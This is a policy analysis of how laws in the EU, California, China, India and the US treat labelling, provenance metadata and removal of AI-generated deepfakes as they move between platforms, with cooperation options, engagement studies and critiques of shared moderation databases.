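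Since 2 August 2026, California's AI Transparency Act has required AI providers with more than a million monthly users to embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio. The disclosure must include the names of the company and the system, the time of creation and a unique identifier. Providers must also offer a free detection tool.

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. AI companies must put a hidden label in the file's metadata with the company's name or code and a content number. If the content could mislead the public, they must also add a visible label. Downloaded files must normally include the visible label, so it can remain when the file is re-uploaded.

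### Posting it

Article 50 also requires deployers, meaning people and organisations that use AI professionally, to disclose deepfakes in a way viewers can see without special tools, so the hidden mark added by the AI company isn't enough. A deployer outside the EU has the same duty if it posts a deepfake on the open internet.

Private users are exempt. The European Commission's example is people who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media. The May 2026 draft had a narrower exemption that did not cover deepfakes people made publicly available, according to a summary on Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' articles. Rijsbosch and colleagues note that the exemption could apply to a large share of social media users. But the Commission treats any activity that regularly brings in money as professional, so not everyone with a personal account is exempt.

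The duty under Article 50 applies to whoever used the AI system. Someone who only reposts another person's deepfake has no duty under the article, even if they repost it for a living. The maker doesn't have to plan for every copy either. For example, a company that shows a deepfake only to its subscribers doesn't have to consider viewers who might see it after someone else spreads it.

The Commission also allows deployers (professional users) to comply by using a very large platform's own labelling tool for their posts on that platform, as long as the label is clear. Such a label usually disappears when someone re-uploads the content.

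Makers of obvious satire or fiction must still disclose a deepfake, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. This makes sense for the original audience but causes trouble when the work spreads to other accounts, as the satirical pictures of Taylor Swift endorsing Donald Trump did. A discreet notice on a comedy account may not reach anyone who sees the picture on a candidate's account.

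China has no comparable exemption for ordinary users. Anyone who posts AI-generated content on a platform must declare it, and nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide the labels.

### Displaying it

The EU regulates platforms mainly through the Digital Services Act. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services, such as harm to elections or public health. Under Article 35(1)(k), one measure they may take is to mark deepfakes prominently "when presented on their online interfaces". This measure covers deceptive images made with any software, not just AI.

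Rijsbosch and colleagues conclude that labelling isn't a direct legal duty. A platform must reduce its risks, but it can argue that other measures work better. However, the Commission's 2024 election guidelines recommend that very large platforms clearly label deepfakes and keep the labels when users re-share the content. Instagram, TikTok and YouTube have also signed a code on disinformation that commits them to policies against manipulative uses of generative AI.

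The recommendation on re-sharing works well inside one platform, where the company controls both posts, but TikTok can't keep its label on a copy that somebody posts on X.

China's measures are much more specific. A platform must check the metadata of uploads and show one of three notices.

| What the platform finds | Notice it must show |
|---|---|
| Metadata that identifies the file as AI-generated | The content is AI-generated |
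| No such metadata, but the user declares it AI-generated | The content may be AI-generated |
| Neither, but a visible AI label or other traces of generation | The content is suspected to be AI-generated |

The different wordings let a platform act on weak evidence without claiming certainty. The third notice is the most likely to catch re-uploads but also the most likely to be wrong, because it can be based on detection software alone.

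India has had similar rules in force since 20 February 2026. Platforms with at least five million registered users in India must ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic, use technical measures to check the answer, and label content they confirm is synthetic. Companies that offer tools for making synthetic media must embed lasting metadata, including an identifier that traces back to the tool, and must not let users remove it. That identifier could help a second platform recognise the file, but the ban on removal applies to the company that offers the tool, not to every platform that later hosts a copy.

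### Passing on a copy

The Commission's guidelines are the closest EU law comes to addressing stripped metadata. A platform that only spreads other people's content is neither a provider nor a deployer, so Article 50 doesn't bind it. The Commission "strongly" encourages such platforms to preserve marks and labels, including machine-readable ones, but regulators can't fine a platform for ignoring this encouragement.

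The Code of Practice also doesn't commit platforms to preserve metadata in every file they handle. Measure 1.2, which IPTC (2026) quotes, commits signatories to keep existing metadata when their own AI system transforms a file. If a user gives an AI editor a marked photograph, the edited version should keep the mark. The measure doesn't cover a video platform that merely transcodes an upload. The Code encourages platforms to preserve metadata, but Slaughter and May finds little in it to show how the marks would survive across so many separate services.

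A regulator could still try to use the Digital Services Act. The Commission believes machine-readable marks help very large platforms find deepfakes, so a platform that destroyed the marks without reading them might be failing to reduce its risks. The argument is weaker against a platform that reads the mark, labels the post and then strips the metadata, because it has informed its own viewers and the harm falls on people using another company's service. The Act concerns risks that arise from a platform's own service, so it isn't clear that this harm counts.

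California addresses the gap directly in AB 853, a law of October 2025 that amended the AI Transparency Act. As enacted, it applies from 1 January 2027 to social media, file-sharing and mass messaging platforms and search engines with more than two million monthly users. They must:

1. detect provenance data that follows a widely adopted specification from an established standards body;
2. tell users when that data reliably shows that AI generated or substantially altered the content, or that a camera captured it;
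3. let users inspect the data;
4. not knowingly strip the data or its digital signature, to the extent that this is technically feasible.

C2PA metadata is the obvious example of such data. AB 853 bans platforms from stripping it, but a platform that copies the old manifest into a transcoded file hasn't stripped it, even though the manifest is no longer valid. The law doesn't spell out whether the platform must sign a new one, as TikTok does in part.

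The word "knowingly" may matter less than it seems. Several published audits provide evidence that large platforms remove metadata, and a company whose own software does so by design would struggle to claim ignorance. "Technically feasible" gives a platform more room to object, though TikTok attaches credentials to downloads, which is evidence that at least one of the largest platforms can do it.

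China goes further by requiring a platform that shows one of the three notices to also add metadata marking the content as AI-generated or possibly AI-generated, with the platform's name or code and a content number. The next platform can then get some information about the content's origin even if the AI company's original label is gone.

This chain lasts only while the file stays on services that follow the Chinese rules. The video of a burning car started on Douyin with an AI notice in February 2026, after the measures had taken effect, and then moved to X and Instagram. Even if Douyin had written the required metadata into the file, X and Instagram would not have had to read it under the rules, since neither serves mainland China.

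### Removing it

In the United States, the main duty to remove sexual deepfakes comes from the Take It Down Act, which became law on 19 May 2025. It gave platforms a year to set up a way for victims to request removal of non-consensual intimate imagery, including AI-made images. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had 48 hours from a valid request to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies".

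The Act doesn't define "identical". If every byte must match, the duty wouldn't cover a copy that a platform had re-encoded. A more practical reading would include near-matches found with a perceptual hash, but a cropped or mirrored copy might still not count. The Act also doesn't explicitly require platforms to block the same image if somebody uploads it again.

Under the Take It Down Act, a platform that receives a removal request can remove only the copies on its own service, and it has no duty to warn other companies or share a digital fingerprint of the image with them. A victim whose picture is on X, Reddit and Telegram has to make three requests, and each 48-hour period starts when that company receives its request.

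In India, platforms have two hours to act on a victim's complaint about intimate imagery and three hours to remove unlawful content after a court or government order. These deadlines apply to each service separately.

EU platforms must process notices of illegal content under the Digital Services Act. The Commission stresses that an AI label doesn't make illegal content lawful, so a labelled sexual deepfake can still be illegal. Scholars cited by Rijsbosch and colleagues think that a missing disclosure under Article 50 of the AI Act probably doesn't by itself oblige a platform to remove a post.

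Since 2 December 2026, the EU has also banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban covers systems designed for this purpose, as well as systems that can easily do it and lack adequate safeguards. It may reduce the number of new images, but it doesn't require anyone to find those already in circulation.

### One deepfake under five sets of rules

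Suppose in January 2027 a private individual uses a large AI company's tool to make a video of a mayor ordering an evacuation, and posts it on platform A. A stranger downloads it and posts it on platform B without a label. Both platforms are large and operate wherever the rules apply. The table shows what each party would have to do. The last row assumes a sexual deepfake of the mayor instead, because the Take It Down Act doesn't cover political fakes.

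| Rules | AI company | Platform A | The stranger | Platform B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Mark the file | Reduce systemic risks, perhaps by labelling | Nothing under Article 50 | Same as A |
| California | Mark the file | Detect and show provenance data, and not knowingly strip it | Nothing | Detect and show any data that remains |
| China | Mark the file | Check it, show a notice and write new metadata | Declare that it is AI-generated | Same as A |
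| India | Label and mark the file | Ask the uploader, check and label | Declare that it is synthetic | Same as A |
| Take It Down Act | No marking duty | Remove it within 48 hours of a valid request | Not publish it, which can be a crime | Remove it after a separate request |

In the EU, only the AI company has a specific marking duty. The maker is a private user, the stranger didn't use the AI system, and both platforms can choose how to reduce their risks. If platform A strips the metadata and platform B doesn't check for a watermark, B's viewers could see an unlabelled fake even though no one has clearly broken Article 50 of the AI Act.

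California's rules would work better if the stranger downloaded the file, because it should still contain the provenance data for B to find. A screen recording would defeat them, because it would contain no C2PA metadata and a company's own watermark may not qualify as data that follows an established standard. In China, B would still have to look for traces of AI in the recording, so the result would depend on how good its detection software was.

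### Enforcement so far

Article 50 has had little time to produce results, since providers of older systems did not have to start marking content until 2 December 2026. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) lists fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for failing to mark content, and up to €35 million or 7% for breaking the ban on intimate deepfake systems. Large companies face whichever figure is higher. National authorities enforce Article 50, but the Commission's AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The AI Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover to make a company comply. Anyone can file a complaint.

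Content made before 2 August 2026 doesn't need marks or labels, even if people keep reposting it. Regulators will therefore have to work out when an unmarked deepfake was made before they can show that its maker broke the rules, and a copy without metadata may not reveal the date.

The Digital Services Act has a longer enforcement record, but not on lost labels. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 over its paid blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into X's AI tool Grok, which had produced sexualised images of real people. That case concerns a platform's own generator, not the stripping of metadata, which affects files from every generator.

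In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission enforces the Take It Down Act's removal duty. California's AI Transparency Act lets the state attorney general and local government lawyers seek $5,000 for each violation, but its duties for platforms haven't begun. China's labelling measures leave penalties to existing laws.

### Small services and large ones

The size thresholds exempt small services, including some of the places where deepfakes start. The EU's risk duties don't apply to a platform with 44 million monthly users, and California's platform duties won't apply to one with 1.9 million. A lightly moderated forum below the thresholds can strip every mark from a file before its users post it on X.

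Lower thresholds would cover more of these sites, but small companies may struggle to afford compliance. Checking C2PA data is fairly cheap, but many companies lack the engineering capacity and access to sign new versions and run several watermark detectors. The EU caps fines for small and medium-sized AI companies at the lower of the two amounts. But the Commission judges technical feasibility objectively, so a small AI company can't avoid marking its output because it lacks the resources.

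The Take It Down Act has no size threshold for platforms. Civil liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, objected that its 48-hour removal deadline would push companies to delete lawful posts without checking them, and a small forum with few moderators has the least time to check. Exempting small forums would also do serious harm, because people can repost intimate images there after the large platforms remove them.

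## What would platforms have to share, and why have they not done so?

Most laws on synthetic media regulate what a platform does with its own copy of a file, and few require it to warn anyone else, so companies that help each other recognise fakes mostly do so voluntarily. They could cooperate in five ways, listed here from least to most demanding.

| Form of cooperation | What passes between companies | Who runs it | Main costs |
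|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping metadata and signing it again on download | A signed record inside the file | Each platform, using C2PA's list of trusted signers | Computing work for the signatures |
| Access to each other's watermark detectors | An answer about whether a file has the mark | The company that owns the watermark | Checking huge numbers of uploads, and more chances for attackers to probe the detector |
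| A fingerprint list for labelling | Fingerprints, each with a note of what somebody has established about the file | A neutral organisation | Staff, false matches, and a new entry for every heavily altered version |
| Alerts about accounts and campaigns | Usernames, web addresses, captions and other signs of a network | An industry association, or the companies themselves | Investigators, and harm to innocent account holders |
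| A joint protocol for fast-moving incidents | Warnings, links and fingerprints within hours | A desk with staff on duty at all times | Round-the-clock staff, and agreement on what counts as an incident |

### How the five forms would work

Keeping metadata is the least demanding step because a platform can start alone. TikTok already does part of this when it writes its own AI labels into downloads. A platform doing this fully would also keep the metadata on files it had failed to label, so that another platform with better software could read it.

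A platform could use a watermark detector in two ways. It could send each upload to the company that owns the watermark, as OpenAI's service for developers already allows, but TikTok, for example, would then be handing copies of its users' videos to OpenAI or Google. Or the owner could give the platform a copy of the detector to run on its own servers, which keeps users' files private but gives thieves more places to steal it from. Either way, a platform could save work by checking only posts that had passed, say, 10,000 views. Among the deepfakes for which Rijsbosch and colleagues had view counts, the median was 160,000 views, so this check would have covered at least half of them, but only after their first 10,000 views.

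A fingerprint list for labelling would resemble the lists of terrorist videos, except that each entry would record a fact about the file, such as "contains OpenAI's watermark" or "real video with a replaced voice", and no judgment about harm. When an upload matched an entry, the platform would apply its own rules to that fact.

The list would have to stay short, because false matches increase with its size. At the earlier rate of one false match per ten million comparisons, even a list of 10,000 fakes would produce about 1,000 false matches a day on a platform with a million daily uploads. The organisation could list only fakes that had already spread widely, and delete entries once people stopped sharing them.

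Alerts cover people and methods instead of files. For example, Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes how the company shares the web addresses of "nudify" services, which turn ordinary photos into fake nudes, through Lantern, the child-safety programme for exchanging signals. Companies have also shared tips about political campaigns. Douek (2020), in *The Rise of Content Cartels*, recounts how Facebook, after a tip from Twitter, investigated accounts that attacked the Hong Kong protests. That exchange was informal, and outsiders could not see what the companies had shared.

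An incident protocol helps platforms respond faster. GIFCT, the industry forum on terrorist content, already has one for filmed attacks. A protocol for deepfakes would need somebody to decide, perhaps within an hour, whether a suspected fake counts as an emergency. That is harder for a politician's supposed confession than for footage of a massacre, because the confession may turn out to be real.

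### The five forms against three cases

The next table shows how each form would work in three cases if X, Meta, TikTok and Reddit took part and 4chan and Telegram didn't. The cases are the sexual images of Taylor Swift, the clips that people took from OpenAI's Sora app in October 2025, and the Stolen Faces network.

| Form | Taylor Swift images | Sora clips | Stolen Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Misses the step onto X, because the files came through 4chan and Telegram | Interrupts the step from Sora to other apps when people post the downloaded file; misses screen recordings | Misses nearly all of it, since TikTok had labelled few of the videos |
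| Detector access | Interrupts uploads to X only if the generator had added a watermark that X could check | Misses them, because OpenAI had not yet adopted SynthID | Misses videos from tools that add no mark |
| Labelling list | Interrupts copies going from X to Reddit and Facebook, but only with a label | Interrupts repeat uploads of a popular clip; misses each new clip | Interrupts reuse of a listed video; misses new scripts and faces |
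| Alerts | Interrupts the earliest step, if somebody reports the 4chan threads to the makers of the image tools | Misses ordinary users; could cover the websites that remove Sora's logo | Interrupts the network on Instagram once TikTok finds it, or the reverse |
| Incident protocol | Interrupts the spread across X, Reddit and Facebook; misses the first post | Interrupts only a clip that causes an emergency | Misses a campaign that grows slowly for three months |

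Forms of information sharing that result in a label help least with the Swift images, because a sexual fake harms the person in it even when everybody knows it is fake. Information about those images would have been useful to the generator's owner, who could have blocked the prompts, and to moderators who could have removed copies.

Alerts work best across the three cases, but only if somebody notices the campaign. Steel and other outside researchers, not the platforms, exposed the Stolen Faces network. An alert system would therefore work better if it accepted reports from researchers as well as from member companies.

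### Do AI labels cost a platform engagement?

Passing on a record helps viewers only if the next platform shows a label, and platforms may worry that labelled posts get fewer likes, comments and shares.

The largest study of how AI disclosure affects engagement, Carney, Riveros and Tully (2026), uses real behaviour on TikTok after the company introduced its disclosure rules. It covered 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, according to Science Says' *“Made with AI” gets lower engagement*. Posts with an AI disclosure got 7% to 8% fewer likes than comparable posts, according to Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?*. Eight preregistered experiments also found lower engagement. The researchers rule out general dislike of AI as the reason. They argue that disclosure weakens the one-sided bond viewers feel with a creator, partly because viewers think the creator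 made less effort.

Sørensen's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* reports much larger effects from two online experiments that Copenhagen Business School researchers ran with almost 700 people. Participants saw the same posts with different labels. For emotional posts, such as an influencer sharing a personal moment, the label "AI-generated" lowered emotional engagement by about 46 percentage points. For informative posts, the drop was about 27 points. Posts labelled as merely improved with AI lost about half as much in both cases.

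Other studies found little or no drop in engagement. *It Works When It Works* reports that AI labels on political images changed people's beliefs about the images' origin but not their stated willingness to engage with them. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions*, showed 105 people labels with three levels of detail, and the more detailed ones did not reduce engagement. The literature review in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) also concludes that a plain label about AI origin has little effect on people's intention to engage.

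The type of post may explain much of the disagreement. People follow influencers partly to feel in contact with a person, and a label damages that feeling. Nobody expects it from a picture of a protest. If so, labels would most reduce the appeal of videos like those of the Stolen Faces network, which relied on stolen human faces to persuade viewers. The TikTok data are stronger evidence than stated intentions because they record what people did. But creators choose whether to disclose, so labeled and unlabeled posts may have differed in ways the comparison did not account for.

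A label that hurts a creator need not hurt the platform, because a viewer who skips a labelled video usually watches the next one, and the platform can sell advertising beside that one too. No study in this group measured how long people stayed on the app. Platforms may still act as if labels cost them money. Michael Wessel, one of the Copenhagen researchers, says that many companies design labels that are easy to overlook, and cites Meta's own figures as showing that only about 0.006% of users engaged with its AI labels. Vague labels may not keep people watching, because Gong, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that ambiguous labels made people uneasy and led them to avoid the content.

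One platform can change creators' incentives without help from the others. Instagram now stops recommending profiles built around an AI-generated person if they lack its label, and resumes when the owner adds it, according to Lindsey Gamble's *Instagram Updates Its AI-Generated Profile Label and Limits Recommendations for Undisclosed Profiles*. Creators who hide their use of AI therefore lose reach, but only if Instagram recognises their profiles as AI-generated.

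### Unlabelled fakes beside labelled ones

When some fakes are labeled, viewers may take a missing label as a sign that a picture is real. Researchers call this the implied authenticity effect. It matters for reposted media because a re-upload typically loses its label while other posts on the same platform keep theirs.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested labels on AI images with 877 Instagram users in Germany. Each person saw 12 Instagram-style posts, six with AI images and six with real news photographs, and judged whether the event shown had happened. One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI images were labelled either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". On a scale from 0 (definitely not authentic) to 100 (definitely authentic), labelled images scored about 9 points lower than unlabelled ones, and the two wordings worked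 equally well. Seeing labels raised the scores of unlabelled images by about 1.9 points.

These numbers allow a rough estimate of how many fakes a platform must label before labelling does more good than harm. If it labels a share *p* of them, the average change in a fake's score is

$$-9.1\,p + 1.9\,(1-p)$$

which is zero when *p* is about 17%. At the 33% that Rijsbosch and colleagues measured for deepfakes on risky topics, fakes would lose 1.7 points on average. So incomplete labelling still beats none, by this measure. The average hides who benefits, though. The people most determined to deceive are the most likely to strip the signals from a file, and their fakes would be among those that gain.

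The 1.9 points may overstate the problem. Most of the rise came from real photographs, whose scores went up by 2.4 points, which is a good result. Scores for unlabelled AI images rose by only 1.1 points, which was not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to show whether the two rises really differ. In two much larger experiments, with 11,044 respondents in all, *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. *It Works When It Works* found almost no overall effect. Its explanation is that labels made later unlabelled fakes seem more human-made but also made people more suspicious of everything, and the two reactions nearly cancelled out.

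Another mistake is to read "AI-generated" as "false". In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), 1,354 people in the United States and the EU rated claims illustrated by AI images or human-made ones. People correctly rejected 84.9% of false claims with labeled AI images and 82.1% of those with unlabeled AI images. When labels were present, however, people believed true claims with AI images less often and false claims with real photographs more often.

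The researchers measured the overall result with a quantity called sensitivity,

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where *H* is the share of true claims that people rated true, *F* is the share of false claims that they rated true, and *z* converts each share into a position on a bell curve. A person who can't tell true from false scores 0. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. Given how cautious the participants were, this corresponds roughly to accepting 41% of true claims and 24% of false ones without labels, and 40% and 25% with them. The harm is tiny, but labels were supposed to help.

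Another group in that experiment saw some wrong labels and still relied on the labels, so viewers would probably believe false matches from a shared list.

### A simple payoff table

Even if every platform would gain from cooperation, each may prefer to let the others do the work, which economists call free riding. Suppose that when company A or B passes on provenance records, it spends 1 unit on engineering and computing and saves the other company 2 units, because that company no longer has to detect those fakes itself. Each cell gives A's result first, then B's.

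| | B passes records on | B strips them |
|---|---|---|
| **A passes records on** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **A strips them** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If platform B passes records on, platform A gets 2 by stripping them and 1 by passing them on too. If B strips them, A gets 0 by also stripping them and loses 1 by passing them on. Whatever B does, A does better by stripping records, and the same holds for B. Both therefore end up with 0, although each would get 1 if both passed records on.

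A fine of more than 1 unit for stripping would reverse the choice, which is roughly how California's rule for 2027 should work. The companies might also manage without a law, because they deal with each other for years. Say that A stops helping for good once B strips a record, and that each company counts next month's results at a fraction *δ* of this month's. Helping every month is worth

$$1+\delta+\delta^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-\delta}$$

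and stripping is worth 2 now and nothing afterwards. Helping is at least as good when *δ* is 0.5 or more, so reasonably patient companies could keep the bargain.

A platform can't easily withhold metadata from another platform that shares nothing in return, because a record inside a file reaches everyone who receives the file. Watermark detectors and alert services cost more to set up, but they can be restricted to members that contribute.

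The table also assumes that B wants to recognise the fakes. If B expects to lose engagement by labelling them, A's record may be useless to B, or even a nuisance. Both companies would then be content to strip the records, and a rule to preserve them would change little unless another rule made the companies show the label.

### Different rules, private data and competition law

Platforms disagree about which posts need a label. According to Rijsbosch and colleagues, Instagram requires creators to label realistic video and audio but not still images. TikTok's rule covers realistic scenes and people, and X requires no labels from creators but bans some kinds of manipulated media. When Gao and colleagues reviewed 40 platforms in 2025, only 18 had rules on labelling AI content. A shared list could record what was done to a file, such as replacing a voice, and each company could then apply its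 own rules, since no single instruction would suit them all.

Platforms disagree even more about removal. In 2019 a manipulated video made Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, appear drunk. Facebook left it up. After the public criticism that followed, YouTube took it down and, Douek recounts, got credit for it. She compares platforms that split in this way to a cartel whose members each gain by breaking the agreement.

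Privacy is the main difficulty with sharing alerts, because they identify people's accounts. When Twitter removed the network that attacked the Hong Kong protests, it also removed innocent accounts. If other companies had acted on the same list without checking, the owners of those accounts would have lost their accounts elsewhere too. Lantern's participants are supposed to investigate for themselves before acting, which protects users but means an alert saves less work.

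Competition law might also be an obstacle. US antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and a joint decision to shut out a creator could look like a boycott. Lawyers disagree on how far this reaches. Gilman and Sperry (2025) ask in the title of *Is There an Empty Set at the Intersection of Antitrust and Content* whether the two subjects overlap at all. TechFreedom's *The First Amendment's Boundary Between Expression and Commerce* introduces nine essays on how the law should treat moderation decisions that publishers make alone or together. Douek cites a Stanford report recommending that Congress create explicit exemptions so that companies could share information about disinformation.

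This risk should be smallest when companies share facts but make their own decisions. A platform can read another's metadata or query its detector without agreeing on what to remove. The risk would be greater under an incident protocol in which all members took a post down together.

### The case against central coordination

Douek uses the term "content cartels" for arrangements in which platforms work together to remove content or people without adequate oversight. In her account, companies first shared fingerprints of child abuse images, where nearly everyone agrees on the definition and the harm. In 2016 they copied the method for terrorist material, which they had initially resisted doing because the definition is much less certain. Cooperation then spread to foreign influence campaigns, and by 2020 people were calling for a shared database of deepfakes. At each step the earlier system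 served as the model, although the new category was harder to define.

When platforms share a list, one mistake affects many services. In 2008 the Internet Watch Foundation added an album cover by the rock band Scorpions to the list of child abuse images that British internet providers used. Providers blocked the Wikipedia article about the album, and most web users in the UK could no longer edit any page on Wikipedia. Child abuse images are the best-defined category of prohibited content, so a list of political deepfakes would probably contain more mistakes.

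A central list also gives governments a single place to apply pressure. Technology companies raised this concern about the terrorism database before they built it, and GIFCT itself grew out of EU politicians' threats to legislate after the attacks in Paris and Brussels. Governments also make mistakes. In April 2019 a French police unit told the Internet Archive to remove more than 500 web addresses as terrorist propaganda, including a page of the free book library Project Gutenberg and a large collection of Grateful Dead concert recordings. Cindy Cohn, executive director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, opposed any central location for censorship decisions.

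Emma Llansó, another civil liberties advocate, has criticised the secrecy of GIFCT's database. When Douek wrote, only members knew what was in it or who had added an item, so a person whose post was removed could not tell which company had made the decision. Small companies could not afford to check each match, so they had little choice but to rely on the database. If ten services remove the same picture, people may assume that each judged it separately.

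Douek accepts some cooperation between companies. When Pinterest acted against anti-vaccine misinformation, its users linked to the same material on other platforms. JustPaste.it, a text-sharing site that one man ran in Poland, became popular with supporters of Islamic State, and he considered blocking Arabic. Joining GIFCT gave him a less drastic option. Douek accepts shared tools where content is illegal, fairly easy to define and costly to detect, provided there is oversight. For legal but disputed speech, she wants each platform to make its own decision in public.

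Her objection is strong against shared removal lists and fairly weak against metadata, which no central body controls and each platform interprets for itself. Watermark detectors fall somewhere between the two. No committee decides which pictures are acceptable, but several AI companies now rely on Google's SynthID. An error in Google's detector, or official pressure on Google, would affect more of the industry as more companies adopt it.

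### Labels, audits and appeals

Using the list only for labels makes each mistake less serious, because a post with a wrong label stays up, but the label still does some damage. In the experiments with 11,044 respondents, labels made people less willing to believe and share posts whose claims were true. Platforms could also use a match to remove or demote a post. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that Instagram had removed or demoted 99.97% of the posts it tagged as synthetic media and reported to the EU's public database of moderation decisions between January 2025 and September 2026. The database has no category for labelling, so this doesn't show how many posts Instagram merely labelled. But a labelling list would need a rule against members quietly using it to demote posts, and some way of enforcing that rule.

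Independent auditors could measure accuracy by checking a random sample of entries. If they checked 1,000 and found no mistakes, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all entries were wrong. GIFCT's first transparency report, about 1,500 words long, instead gave the number of fingerprints as its main measure. Douek argues that this rewards adding entries and does nothing for accuracy. Auditors would need the original files, which GIFCT's members delete after a time. Keeping the originals would be easier to justify for public political fakes than for intimate images.

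Platforms would have to share the results of successful appeals. At present, a person may win an appeal on one platform while the faulty database entry keeps matching the same picture on the others. Douek proposes that a successful appeal on any platform should correct the shared database for all members. This could leave users of small sites better off than they are now, because a small company that can't afford its own appeals department could rely on the shared one. She also praises Cloudflare, an internet services company, for letting customers adjust how its matching tool works on their own sites.

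These replies address errors better than they address government pressure. An audit can discover that officials pushed an entry onto the list, but usually only after the damage is done. The organisation could publish every official request and record which member added each entry, so that other members could refuse it. It could also limit entries to facts about how a file was made. A government that wanted to suppress a genuine video would then have to persuade the organisation to record a false claim, which an auditor could check against the file.

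### What the industry promised and delivered

Several companies made public commitments in 2024, mostly about their own labels. The table compares these commitments, and a later one from OpenAI, with what the companies had done by late 2026.

| Company | Promise | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Tell people when realistic content is AI-made (February 2024) | Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images in March and 14 of 17 test files in September |
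| LinkedIn | Help everyone identify AI images and video accurately (May 2024) | Labelled 67% of test files in March |
| TikTok | Label AI content from other companies' tools automatically (May 2024) | Labelled 10 of 17 test files in September; writes its own labels into downloads |
| Google | Help people understand how somebody created and changed content (September 2024) | YouTube labelled 5 of 8 test videos in September; public SynthID Detector website since October |
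| OpenAI | Support checks that work across platforms (May 2026) | Developer access to its checker since July; Google's public detector reads its watermark |

OpenAI and Google have done the most to open their detectors, and TikTok has done the most to pass labels on. TikTok promised to label AI-generated content automatically, as MacRumors' *TikTok Becomes First Social Network to Auto Label AI-Generated Content* (2024) reported, but it missed several files from other companies' tools. Gutelle (2026) reports that TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026, but doubts that this will achieve much while the app makes it easy and profitable to post AI videos.

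Members of that committee do not always use the standard. Meta is a member, but its AI image in the September test still had only the simpler unsigned metadata. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI Transparency Act, told Indicator that its March audit showed nobody could take the companies' voluntary commitments seriously. That seems too harsh given the later evidence, since Instagram improved greatly within six months, but it improved as legal duties were taking effect.

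The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together technology companies and civil society groups, published voluntary guidelines on synthetic media in 2023. OpenAI, TikTok and WITNESS were among the first to back them, yet TikTok missed both OpenAI files in the September test. After the first Indicator audit, Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI asked companies to name the specific technical obstacles so that others could help remove them. WITNESS has no platform, so it has contributed through pressure and testing, including the August 2026 check of AI companies' detectors. Its staff told Indicator that the industry still needed to act together.

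Companies came closest to promising this kind of cooperation at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, when twenty of them, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X, signed an accord against deceptive AI content in that year's elections. They agreed to share good practices and to explore ways of sharing tools and technical signals when incidents occurred. Agreeing to "explore" committed them to very little, and the main shared fingerprint lists still don't cover political deepfakes. The accord applied only to elections in 2024, so it didn't cover the fake Carney announcement that spread between TikTok and X before the Canadian election in April 2025.
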